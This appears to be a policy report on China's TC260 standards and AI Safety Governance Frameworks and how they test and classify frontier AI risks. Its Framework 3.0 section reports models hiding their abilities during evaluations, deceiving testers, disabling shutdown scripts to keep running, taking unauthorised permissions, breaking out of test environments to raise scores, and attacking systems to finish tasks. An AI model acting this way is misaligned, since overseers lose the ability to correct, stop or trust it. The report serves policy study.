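# How China's TC260 standards and AI Safety Governance Framework classify frontier AI risk

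## The standards committee, its documents and their legal force

China governs artificial intelligence through a few binding rules, a much larger body of technical standards, and guidance that has no legal force. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes most of the national standards on AI safety. Two of its documents matter most for advanced models. The 2024 Basic Requirements set out how a company should test a generative AI service offered to the public. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has reissued every September since 2024, surveys AI risks more broadly, from invented facts to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

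Governments and companies outside China have begun to sort frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, into risk tiers, based on either what a model can do in tests or how much computation was used to train it. It is harder to tell whether China is doing the same, partly because its documents differ so much in legal force. Classifying an advanced model under these documents therefore requires first knowing who wrote each one and whether companies must follow it.

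### TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration

China set up TC260 on 15 April 2002, according to *全国信息安全标准化技术委员会 (National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee) (TC260)*, an entry in the cyber policy database of UNIDIR, a United Nations research institute. TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which issues national standards together with the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). In practice it takes guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260 as an organisation under the CAC.

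Senior officials also link TC260 to the CAC. According to USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao*, Zhao Zeliang was at one time vice chairman of TC260, chief engineer of the CAC and head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau. Wang Jingtao, a CAC deputy director, was scheduled to address TC260's plenary on 31 March 2026, according to the agenda published by SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.

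Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) argued that the CAC had stopped rushing out binding law after its generative AI rules and was maintaining its influence through TC260's yearly Frameworks. That reading is now slightly dated, because the CAC released binding measures on human-like AI companions in April 2026 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in China*, 2026). Standards work now runs alongside new rules.

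### The documents and their drafters

The main texts, in order of date:

- October 2023: a preliminary draft of the Basic Requirements.
- 29 February 2024: the finished text, numbered TC260-003, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).
- 17 May 2024: a draft national standard to succeed it, SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).
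- 9 September 2024: TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).
- 26 January 2025: the draft AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), a plan for future standards.
- 25 April 2025: the final national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, or SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025.
- 15 September 2025: Framework 2.0.
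- 15 July 2026: a draft national standard on grading AI applications, which Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, introduced to English readers.
- 14 September 2026: TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

Companies that have to meet the Basic Requirements also helped write them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud are listed as drafters of both the 2024 and 2025 texts, alongside universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek joined for the national standard. SESEC reported that no European company was among the principal drafters in 2024. Foreign firms could question the drafters in closed-door sessions and email comments, and a few objected to parts of the draft.

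A different team produced each version of the Framework. TC260 led the work on version 1.0. CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre, organised version 2.0, according to the CAC announcement that Geopolitechs reproduced. TC260 organised version 3.0 with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre, research institutes and companies, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC guided versions 2.0 and 3.0.

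### What binds and what does not

| Kind of text | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services | Companies must comply |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025 | Voluntary on paper, but regulators rely on it |
| TC260 technical document | TC260-003 | A stopgap where no national standard exists yet |
| Framework | Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | Guidance only |

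Companies must follow China's mandatory national standards, which are marked GB rather than GB/T. One of these, the standard on labelling AI-generated content, took effect on 1 September 2025 and, according to DLA Piper, supplies the technical detail for a set of binding labelling measures. Companies may choose whether to comply with a recommended standard, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). The same article describes TC260's technical documents as interim "quasi-standards". SESEC found that TC260 chose that form for the Basic Requirements in 2024 because companies urgently needed something to work with, and a technical document can skip the open call for drafters that a standard needs.

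In practice, the documents differ in ways the table doesn't show. The CAC's announcement of Framework 2.0 describes it as a TC260 technical document, which formally gives it the same status as TC260-003, the Basic Requirements. Yet a company can ignore the Framework with few immediate consequences, while it cannot safely ignore the Basic Requirements. The difference comes from filing, the registration with the CAC that public generative AI services need before launch. The Interim Measures require a provider that files to carry out a security assessment, and TC260 then specified that providers should follow chapter 9 of TC260-003 and submit the report. The national standard has taken over that role, and SAMR and SAC state in its introduction that it supports filing, testing and evaluation. A provider could presumably assess its service some other way, but it would then have to persuade the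 officials handling the filing to accept the assessment.

China Briefing (2026) describes the same pattern across Chinese technology law. Regulators use recommended standards to judge whether companies have complied with binding statutes, and state-owned buyers may require them in tenders before any law does. The consultancy behind China Briefing sells compliance advice, so it has some reason to overstate the burden. For generative AI, though, the wording of TC260-003 and Chinese industry's reaction to one of its clauses both support the claim. The clause allowed providers to build only on foundation models already on file with the regulator. According to Geopolitechs, companies and experts opposed it as if it were law, and the drafters left it out of the May 2024 version.

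In a note to their translation of the 2025 standard, CSET's staff doubt that officials can enforce the more stringent measures while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release models so fast.

Even the Frameworks may have some influence, though this is one scholar's expectation. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that version 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for measuring companies (interview text in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

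### How a Framework becomes a standard

The Framework matters most for the standards that come out of it. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 released its draft AI Safety Standards System for comment until 21 February 2025. The draft pairs the Framework's risks, three types inside AI systems and four that arise in use, with standards that could reduce them. According to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), TC260 had by then published 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three implementation guidelines on AI. It was working on one mandatory standard, six recommended ones and one more guideline.

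The draft went beyond everyday security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation, picked out the parts on frontier risks. Standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks already existed or were under way. TC260 also planned new ones on:

- loss of control
- safety alignment, meaning training a model to act as its developers intend
- test benchmarks and risk assessment
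- AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own
- models that handle images and sound as well as text
- guardrails, the technical limits on what a model may do

The draft proposed an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" to address loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. In December 2024, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology created an AI standards committee that rivals TC260. That committee circulated its own plans in March 2025, which included risk classification and agent safety.

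The first standards completed under the plan were more ordinary. Sheehan and Singer report that by October 2025 they included standards on labelling AI-generated content. Labelling serves the government's long-standing interest in controlling information. Sheehan and Singer still expect China to turn its Framework into standards and rules much faster than the United States has with the comparable risk framework from its National Institute of Standards and Technology. Progress on the grading standard supports that expectation so far. Framework 2.0 introduced a way of grading AI risks, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on it ten days later, and a full draft was ready the following July.

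Sheehan and Singer consider whether the Frameworks are mainly diplomacy and conclude that they are not. TC260 does issue them in Chinese and English, and presents them as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal to other countries. But it launched version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and the standards that followed version 1.0 were Chinese ones for Chinese companies. The standards are the better evidence, since TC260 may have chosen the launch venue for convenience.

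### Classification, grading and the word 安全

Chinese officials distinguish between classification (分类) and grading (分级), which English speakers tend to conflate. Classification sorts risks or applications by kind, such as data leaks or cyberattacks, while grading ranks them by seriousness and is the only one of the two that produces tiers. TC260's Framework 3.0 covers the classification of risks in a chapter of the main text and the principles for grading in an appendix. A developer therefore can't determine a model's tier from the long list of catastrophic dangers in the classification chapter.

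The word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", and English translations differ. The Basic Requirements has "security" in its own English title. CSET's translators chose "safety", judging that the text deals mostly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate sabotage. TC260 uses "safety" in the English title of the Framework. An "AI security standard" in one source and an "AI safety standard" in another may well be the same document.

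### Three ways to draw a risk tier

A regulator can grade AI risk by use, as the European Union's AI Act does when it lists systems for hiring or credit scoring as high-risk. The same language model can therefore be high-risk in a recruitment tool but not in a recipe app. Grading by use focuses attention on where people can get hurt, but it suits general-purpose models poorly because nobody can list in advance everything their users will try.

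Another basis is a capability threshold, a tested ability, such as real help in making a weapon, that triggers extra duties or safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy rather than a law, set one such threshold at the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reached it. Concordia AI reports that when 17 Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, the state think tank running the scheme pointed them to OpenAI's policy and a similar one from Anthropic. A capability threshold addresses the danger directly, but it depends on reliable tests. TC260's Framework 3.0 cites reports of models that lowered their performance once they detected that they were being evaluated.

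The third basis is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Models trained with more than a set amount, called a compute threshold, are subject to extra legal duties. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations.

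The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may contest this. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days at full speed. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

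The United States set its federal threshold ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order, including its reporting threshold, on 20 January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish safety information about new models and report critical incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois's governor signed an AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. New York's RAISE Act, which also uses 10^26, takes effect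 on 1 January 2027.

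## Testing a generative AI service under the Basic Requirements

### Which services need testing

The duty to test comes from the Interim Measures, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, according to the translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Selling access through an API also counts as providing a service.

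The Measures don't cover a company or research institute that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer could train the most capable model in the country, use it only to write its own software, and have nothing to file or test under these rules. The Measures also don't mention publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Among public-facing services, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only for those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment for every public-facing service (Library of Congress, 2023). The CAC selects services by their influence over the public, which has little to do with how dangerous a model's abilities are.

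The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months. Applications that only call a filed model through an interface register with a local CAC office instead, and 955 had done so.

The Measures call for generative AI services to be graded but set no grades themselves. Article 3 commits the state to "graded management by category", and Article 16 requires government departments to write rules or guidelines for it.

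### The 31 risks

Nearly every test in the Basic Requirements depends on an appendix of 31 risks, which the 2024 and 2025 texts sort into the same five categories. The numbers here and below come from CSET's translations of both texts.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
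| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Individual rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health | 140 |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

The categories closely follow the five numbered duties in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The first category is the most political, though it also covers terrorism and pornography, which many other governments restrict. The first category and discrimination together account for 17 of the 31 risks and, at the recommended minimums, 850 of the 1,130 test questions, or about three quarters.

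Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* described the 2024 text as focused on "content safety (or ideological security)". The draft that followed it was the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). CSET's staff thought this draft dealt mainly with content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

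None of the 31 entries mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A provider could include a test question about making a pathogen under national security or harm to health, but the appendix does not require one.

### Screening the training data

Testing starts before data collection, when the provider takes a random sample from each proposed source, which SAMR and SAC define as a web domain, a data supplier, an open-source dataset or the like. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. The term covers the 29 risks in the first four categories in the table. After collection, the provider samples the source again and may not use the data for training if it exceeds the same 5% limit.

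The texts set no minimum sample size for these checks on individual sources. A provider that examined 1,000 items from one website would have to exclude the site if more than 50 were bad. An assessor later reviews at least 10% of the provider's records of these checks.

The provider must then filter all the data that remains, using keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) or human reviewers. Two sampling tests show whether the filtering worked:

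- People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks.
- Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be free of them.

Suppose a provider has a corpus of ten million text items. Its reviewers read 4,000 of them, and its software checks one million. Up to 160 items are allowed to fail in the first sample and up to 20,000 in the second. A corpus drawn entirely from sources at the 5% limit would probably fail both tests unless the provider filtered it well.

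The human sample stays at 4,000 items however large the corpus is. This is stricter than it looks, because the precision of a random sample depends mostly on its own size. A corpus with exactly 4% bad items would pass the human check about half the time, and one with 5% would almost never pass. The result also depends on the reviewers' judgement, and some of the categories are vague.

The 2024 text, TC260-003, draws both samples from the corpus as a whole. The 2025 standard draws them separately for each type of data. If the ten million items were eight million texts and two million images, reviewers would look at 4,000 of each, and software would check 800,000 texts and 200,000 images. The software check would allow up to 16,000 texts and 4,000 images to fail, and a low failure rate among the texts could no longer offset a high one among the images.

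SAMR and SAC also added detailed checks on how the provider obtained the data, and these allow no failures at all. If the provider had gathered all ten million items itself, an assessor would:

- check at least 1,000 for collection records, such as a timestamp and a source
- check 100 of those for material whose owners had forbidden collection
- draw at least 4,000 items from the whole corpus to look for personal information, and at least 4,000 to look for sensitive personal information, such as medical records

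Every item containing personal information needs the person's consent or another legal basis, so a single medical record without either is enough for the sample to fail. The manual content check allows up to 160 bad items.

### Testing the model's answers

To test the model itself, the provider first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The bank should include at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums account for the 1,130 questions in the table, and the provider chooses how to distribute the remaining 870. The provider should update the bank at least once a month and a separate library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords every week.

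The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions from the question bank and has people judge the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The provider repeats the test with software. TC260-003 required separate rounds for keyword matching and for classifiers, but the 2025 standard merges them into one. The 2025 standard also requires the bank to cover every language and output type the service supports.

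Two more tests concern refusals. For the first, the provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, covering the 17 political and discrimination risks, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. For the second, the provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300. These include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Without the second test, a provider could pass the first by making its model refuse every question about politics.

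A specialised model doesn't have to answer questions on all these subjects. A provider can leave irrelevant subjects out of the second bank but should then add them to the first, so that the model learns to decline questions about them.

For the provider with ten million text items, the main tests come to this, with each sample at its minimum:

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
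| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean | 160 |
| Training data, judged by software | 1,000,000 items | 98% clean | 20,000 |
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% clean | 100 |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% clean | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

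TC260-003 requires the pass marks but recommends the sizes of the question banks. In the national standard, SAMR and SAC kept the 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers in the main text but moved the other samples and pass marks to an appendix labelled "for reference".

The 90% pass mark would be strange for catastrophic risks, because a model could give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. The test also counts all bad answers equally, so an insulting remark about people from another province counts the same as incitement to terrorism.

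### Reporting and enforcement

Under TC260-003, a provider can test its own service or hire an outside assessor. The report records whether the service conforms to each clause and gives an overall conclusion that it meets the requirements fully, partially or not at all. These conclusions describe compliance, so a harmless service with poor paperwork could do worse than a powerful, well-documented one. A provider that misses a requirement can argue that another measure works as well or submit a plan to meet the requirement later. The company's legal representative signs the report, as do the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part. The 2025 standard does not require an overall conclusion or signatures.

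The provider thus writes the test questions and also marks the answers, unless it hires someone else to mark them. This partly supports the CSET translators' doubt that officials can enforce the national standard's stricter measures.

Filing gives officials a chance to examine a service before launch, but updates are harder to police. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, published in October 2023, would have required providers to reassess a model after every important update and file again. The February 2024 text kept the reassessment, which the provider organises itself, but dropped the second filing. The 2025 standard does the same, and neither text defines an "important" update.

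The Interim Measures provide for changes to a filing, but the Cyberspace Administration of China reported only one changed filing in September and October 2026 and gave no details of the change. With more than a thousand services on file, most model updates probably never appear in the filing record.

### The sentence on long-term risks

In one sentence of its general provisions, the February 2024 text, TC260-003, mentions the dangers that dominate Western debates about frontier AI. It tells providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about systems that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The general provisions of TC260's October 2023 draft had no such sentence.

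The sentence has no test attached, because it is in chapter 4 and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. A provider could therefore report full conformity without asking its model any questions about pathogens. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI pointed out that the document had no concrete testing requirements for these risks, and that the first draft of the national standard did not specify them at all.

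That draft, which the State Administration for Market Regulation released in May 2024, replaced the general provisions with an overview of cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It omitted the sentence on long-term risks, as does the final standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The final standard has no chapter of general provisions and doesn't mention self-replication or biological or chemical weapons.

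At the time of the talk, it still seemed possible that the final standard would cover these risks. TC260 had just published Framework 1.0, which discusses them at more length, and Ng thought it might indicate what the standard would include. SAMR and SAC issued the standard seven months after the Framework, and it omits these risks. Neither text includes a reason, but the drafters may have decided that such risks belonged in the Framework, or that a standard used for filing should contain only what an assessor can check.

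The national standard became stricter about attacks on the model itself. SAMR and SAC require providers to monitor for malicious inputs, check regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and repair any they find. These measures do little to stop users from getting the model's help with attacks on others.

Ng also argued that because developers already have to assess their models and submit the results, regulators who became worried about biological weapons could add a test for them to the existing procedure. The final standard does not undercut this argument, which seems right administratively. But a question bank with a 90% pass mark would be a poor template for such a test, because the concern is how much real help a model can give, and one good answer may be enough.

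### Size, compute and capability

No requirement in either text depends on a model's parameter count, training compute or performance on tests of dangerous capabilities. A small chatbot must meet the same 90% threshold for safe answers as the most capable public model in China.

The duties do vary in other ways, mostly with how a service is used and partly with how many users it has. SAMR and SAC require protection suited to the level of risk for services used in critical infrastructure, public security, medicine, counselling or finance. Services for children need controls for guardians, and models that run on a phone need a way to receive security updates. Providers must employ more people to monitor larger services.

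The software check on training data comes closest to an exception, because its 10% sample grows with the corpus. A provider with ten billion items would have to check a billion. Larger models usually train on more data, so their developers tend to have more items to check. But the pass mark remains 98%, and using a hundred times more compute on the same corpus doesn't increase the number of items to check.

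## Where the Frameworks list weapons misuse and loss of control

The Framework lists weapons misuse and loss of control, which the Basic Requirements don't require testing for. These risks can be hard to find because TC260 has changed the Framework's categories and moved some risks between them. TC260 also proposes technical countermeasures for the risks it lists, which give a rough idea of how thoroughly the drafters had considered each one.

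### Version 1.0 (2024)

TC260 lists 26 risks in version 1.0 of the Framework. Thirteen are "inherent" risks, which come from flaws in models, data or computing systems. The other 13 arise when people use AI, and TC260 sorts them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

TC260 lists weapons among the real-world risks, in entry 3.2.2(c) on "dual-use" technologies (those with both civilian and military uses). It worries that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles. The entry also covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit flaws in a wide range of targets. More ordinary hacking, such as cracking passwords or sending phishing emails, has its own entry among the cyberspace risks.

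Uncontrollable AI is the last risk on the list. TC260 lists it under ethical risks, as 3.2.4(c), after discrimination and changing views on employment, fertility and education. TC260 describes it in one sentence as a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans.

Issue 17 of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described the document as giving frontier risks "substantial treatment". That is fair by comparison with the single sentence on long-term risks in the February 2024 Basic Requirements, although the weapons and loss-of-control entries are also just a sentence each. The countermeasures are thinner still. A table at the end of version 1.0 pairs each risk with numbered technical measures:

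| Danger | Entry | Paired measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | 3.2.1(d), cyberspace | Protect the model from interference and tampering |
| Nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons | 3.2.2(c), real-world | Limit services to their intended use and cut features open to abuse; trace end uses to prevent weapons manufacture |
| Uncontrollable AI | 3.2.4(c), ethical | Equip AI in key sectors with emergency controls |

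A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could follow both weapons measures, since it can remove features and see what customers are doing. Neither measure works once someone has downloaded a model's weights. The most relevant measure in the document is 4.1.2(c), under which developers keep sensitive data about weapons and missiles out of the training data. But the table pairs it with improper training data and data leaks, and omits it from the row on weapons.

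The measure for cyberattacks protects only the model, not the people under attack. For uncontrollable AI, TC260 wants emergency controls on systems in government, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health. These controls might not cover a model that copied itself out of a developer's laboratory. TC260 proposes no test for self-replication or power-seeking.

Some of the pairings look careless. For accidents involving self-driving cars or AI diagnosis, the only technical measure in the table is tracing end uses to prevent weapons manufacture. The table also gives one list of governance policies for all 13 application risks, so biological weapons get the same policies as "information cocoons", in which people see only what matches their existing interests. No single pairing should be given much weight, but the drafters evidently had few specific measures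 for the most serious risks.

### Version 2.0 (2025)

In version 2.0, TC260 added a third category, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society. In a CCTV News interview, law professor Wen Yuheng gave employment and ethics as examples. The "ethical" risks of version 1.0, including uncontrollable AI, fit naturally into this category.

TC260 also expanded its discussion of weapons to warn of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably involves dual-use knowledge. TC260 feared that extremists and terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer.

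Searching the text for "loss of control" can mislead readers, because the phrase here refers to people losing control of dangerous knowledge, while the AI may be working exactly as its user wishes. In version 1.0, TC260 used the same phrase for malfunctions in systems such as self-driving cars. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Chinese writing had no established definition of the term for AI. The glossary distinguishes between a thing ceasing to follow set rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it.

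One countermeasure for weapons was to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. Sheehan and Singer cite it as part of version 2.0, but TC260 had used almost the same words a year earlier. Excluding the data does little about retrieval, because a model can still look up documents that were not in its training data.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were a newer concern. Version 1.0 mentioned open source only as something to promote, partly to make China's supply of AI technology more secure. Version 2.0 contains what Sheehan and Singer describe as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks. A flaw in an open base model could spread to every product built on it, and criminals could more easily train "malicious models". TC260's countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer find this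 countermeasure unsatisfying, and it doesn't address criminals, who would be changing the model on purpose.

For loss of control over AI itself, TC260 proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. This improved on version 1.0 because the measure at least fits the danger. It works best when a company runs the model on its own computers, because a developer has no comparable switch for copies that other people have downloaded.

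TC260 also added an appendix on trustworthy AI and put human control first among its principles. Developers should build in human control at critical stages so that people keep the final say over decisions. China Daily reported that the main text gained a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that TC260 also rewrote the safety guidelines to give technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life.

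### Version 3.0 (2026)

The largest change in version 3.0 is that TC260 now lists models misbehaving on their own as an inherent risk, in entry 2.1.1(d), "behaviour departing from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

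Two years earlier, TC260 had listed acquiring outside resources in its ethical entry on what AI might do in the future. It now describes this as a flaw that current models can have. The new entry doesn't mention self-awareness, so it can apply to a model without anyone deciding whether machines are conscious.

A box below the entry gives the evidence. Besides the models that lowered their performance during evaluations, TC260 cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down and changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Other models broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, interrupt it or trust the results of its safety tests. The reports also expose a weakness in version 2.0's one-click control, which would be of little use if the model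 could edit the software behind the button.

TC260 also moved part of the open-weight problem into the inherent category. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy. In the same entry, TC260 criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them.

Among the application risks, cyberattacks now have their own section, 2.2.3. Its first entry covers people who direct complex attacks in ordinary language, or who build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. The second risk is that defences based on fixed rules and known attack patterns could fail. The third is that an AI agent with a legitimate task decides on its own to attack a computer system because that would help it finish. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause widespread incidents without warning. A second box describes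 tests in which advanced models repeatedly carried out simulated multi-step attacks and broke out of their test environments.

TC260 also covers agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots and vehicles, in separate sections. An agent could misunderstand its user's intention, or an attacker could hijack its goal or corrupt its memory. In a group of robots or vehicles, one unit going out of control could set off a chain of failures. Wen told CCTV News that since late 2025 models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what agents do online can now affect the physical world.

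Escape from human control is still on the list as a possible derivative risk. A reader looking for loss of control in version 3.0 therefore has to check all three categories:

| What happens | Category | Where the countermeasures are |
|---|---|---|
| A model deceives testers or takes permissions it was not given | Inherent, 2.1.1(d) | 3.1 |
| An agent launches a cyberattack to finish a legitimate task | Application, 2.2.3(c) | 3.2 |
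| AI escapes human control | Derivative, 2.3 | 3.3 |

Version 3.0 also has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents, longer than those on grading and trustworthy AI combined. The principle on loss of control now specifically mentions agents and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 promises timely action against threats to human survival and development, which the equivalent principle in version 1.0 did not mention. It also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

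In the preface, TC260 also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. It says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, and that people need to watch whether the technology's speed and direction could exceed what humans can foresee and control.

Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, told state media that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. In the report on China National Radio's website, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Outside checks would matter a good deal for deceptive models because the Basic Requirements let a provider write its own test questions and mark the answers.

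### How much weight the dangers carry

Version 2.0's longer list contains nearly thirty risks by Sheehan and Singer's count, but it doesn't show how the government ranks them. They expect the Communist Party to keep putting control of politically sensitive content first, because that has driven China's binding AI rules so far, while privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a smaller part. The Basic Requirements support this expectation, since they call for hundreds of questions on politics and discrimination but don't require any on weapons. Still, Sheehan and Singer see the new material on weapons, open models and human control as an attempt to prepare for large-scale risks before they arrive.

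Two Chinese scholars put more emphasis on the change. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0. In a commentary quoted by Sheehan and Singer, he wrote that the new version had brought existential risks, such as AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable behaviour, into "policy considerations". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called version 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. According to China Daily, Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website. The CAC had guided the drafting and was unlikely to publish a harsh review, but its decision to publish Wang's commentary shows which parts of the Framework it was happy to promote.

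Other official and semi-official work gave these dangers less weight. Issue 24 of AI Safety in China covered a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most tasks). The think tank made this risk a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. The same issue noted that China's arms control white paper discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but left out other ways AI could contribute to weapons or cyberattacks.

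The think tank's ranking predates version 3.0. Reports of a model disabling a shutdown script make it harder to treat the whole problem as remote, though that is far from a model seizing power. Official attention also seems to have grown. On 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 came out, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

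### Whether the concern is sincere

Some of the language in the Frameworks is suited to diplomacy. Geopolitechs reported a statement by an official from CNCERT/CC, which organised version 2.0, that the new version would help countries cooperate on AI safety and share the technology's benefits worldwide. Sceptics can also point to how little China has promised abroad. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that China's willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety "is low", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

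Sceptics can also point to events in September 2026. During a visit to Washington, President Xi Jinping said that AI must remain under human control. Yet when American AI leaders called for slower development of frontier models that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to any slowdown, but they did agree to hold talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

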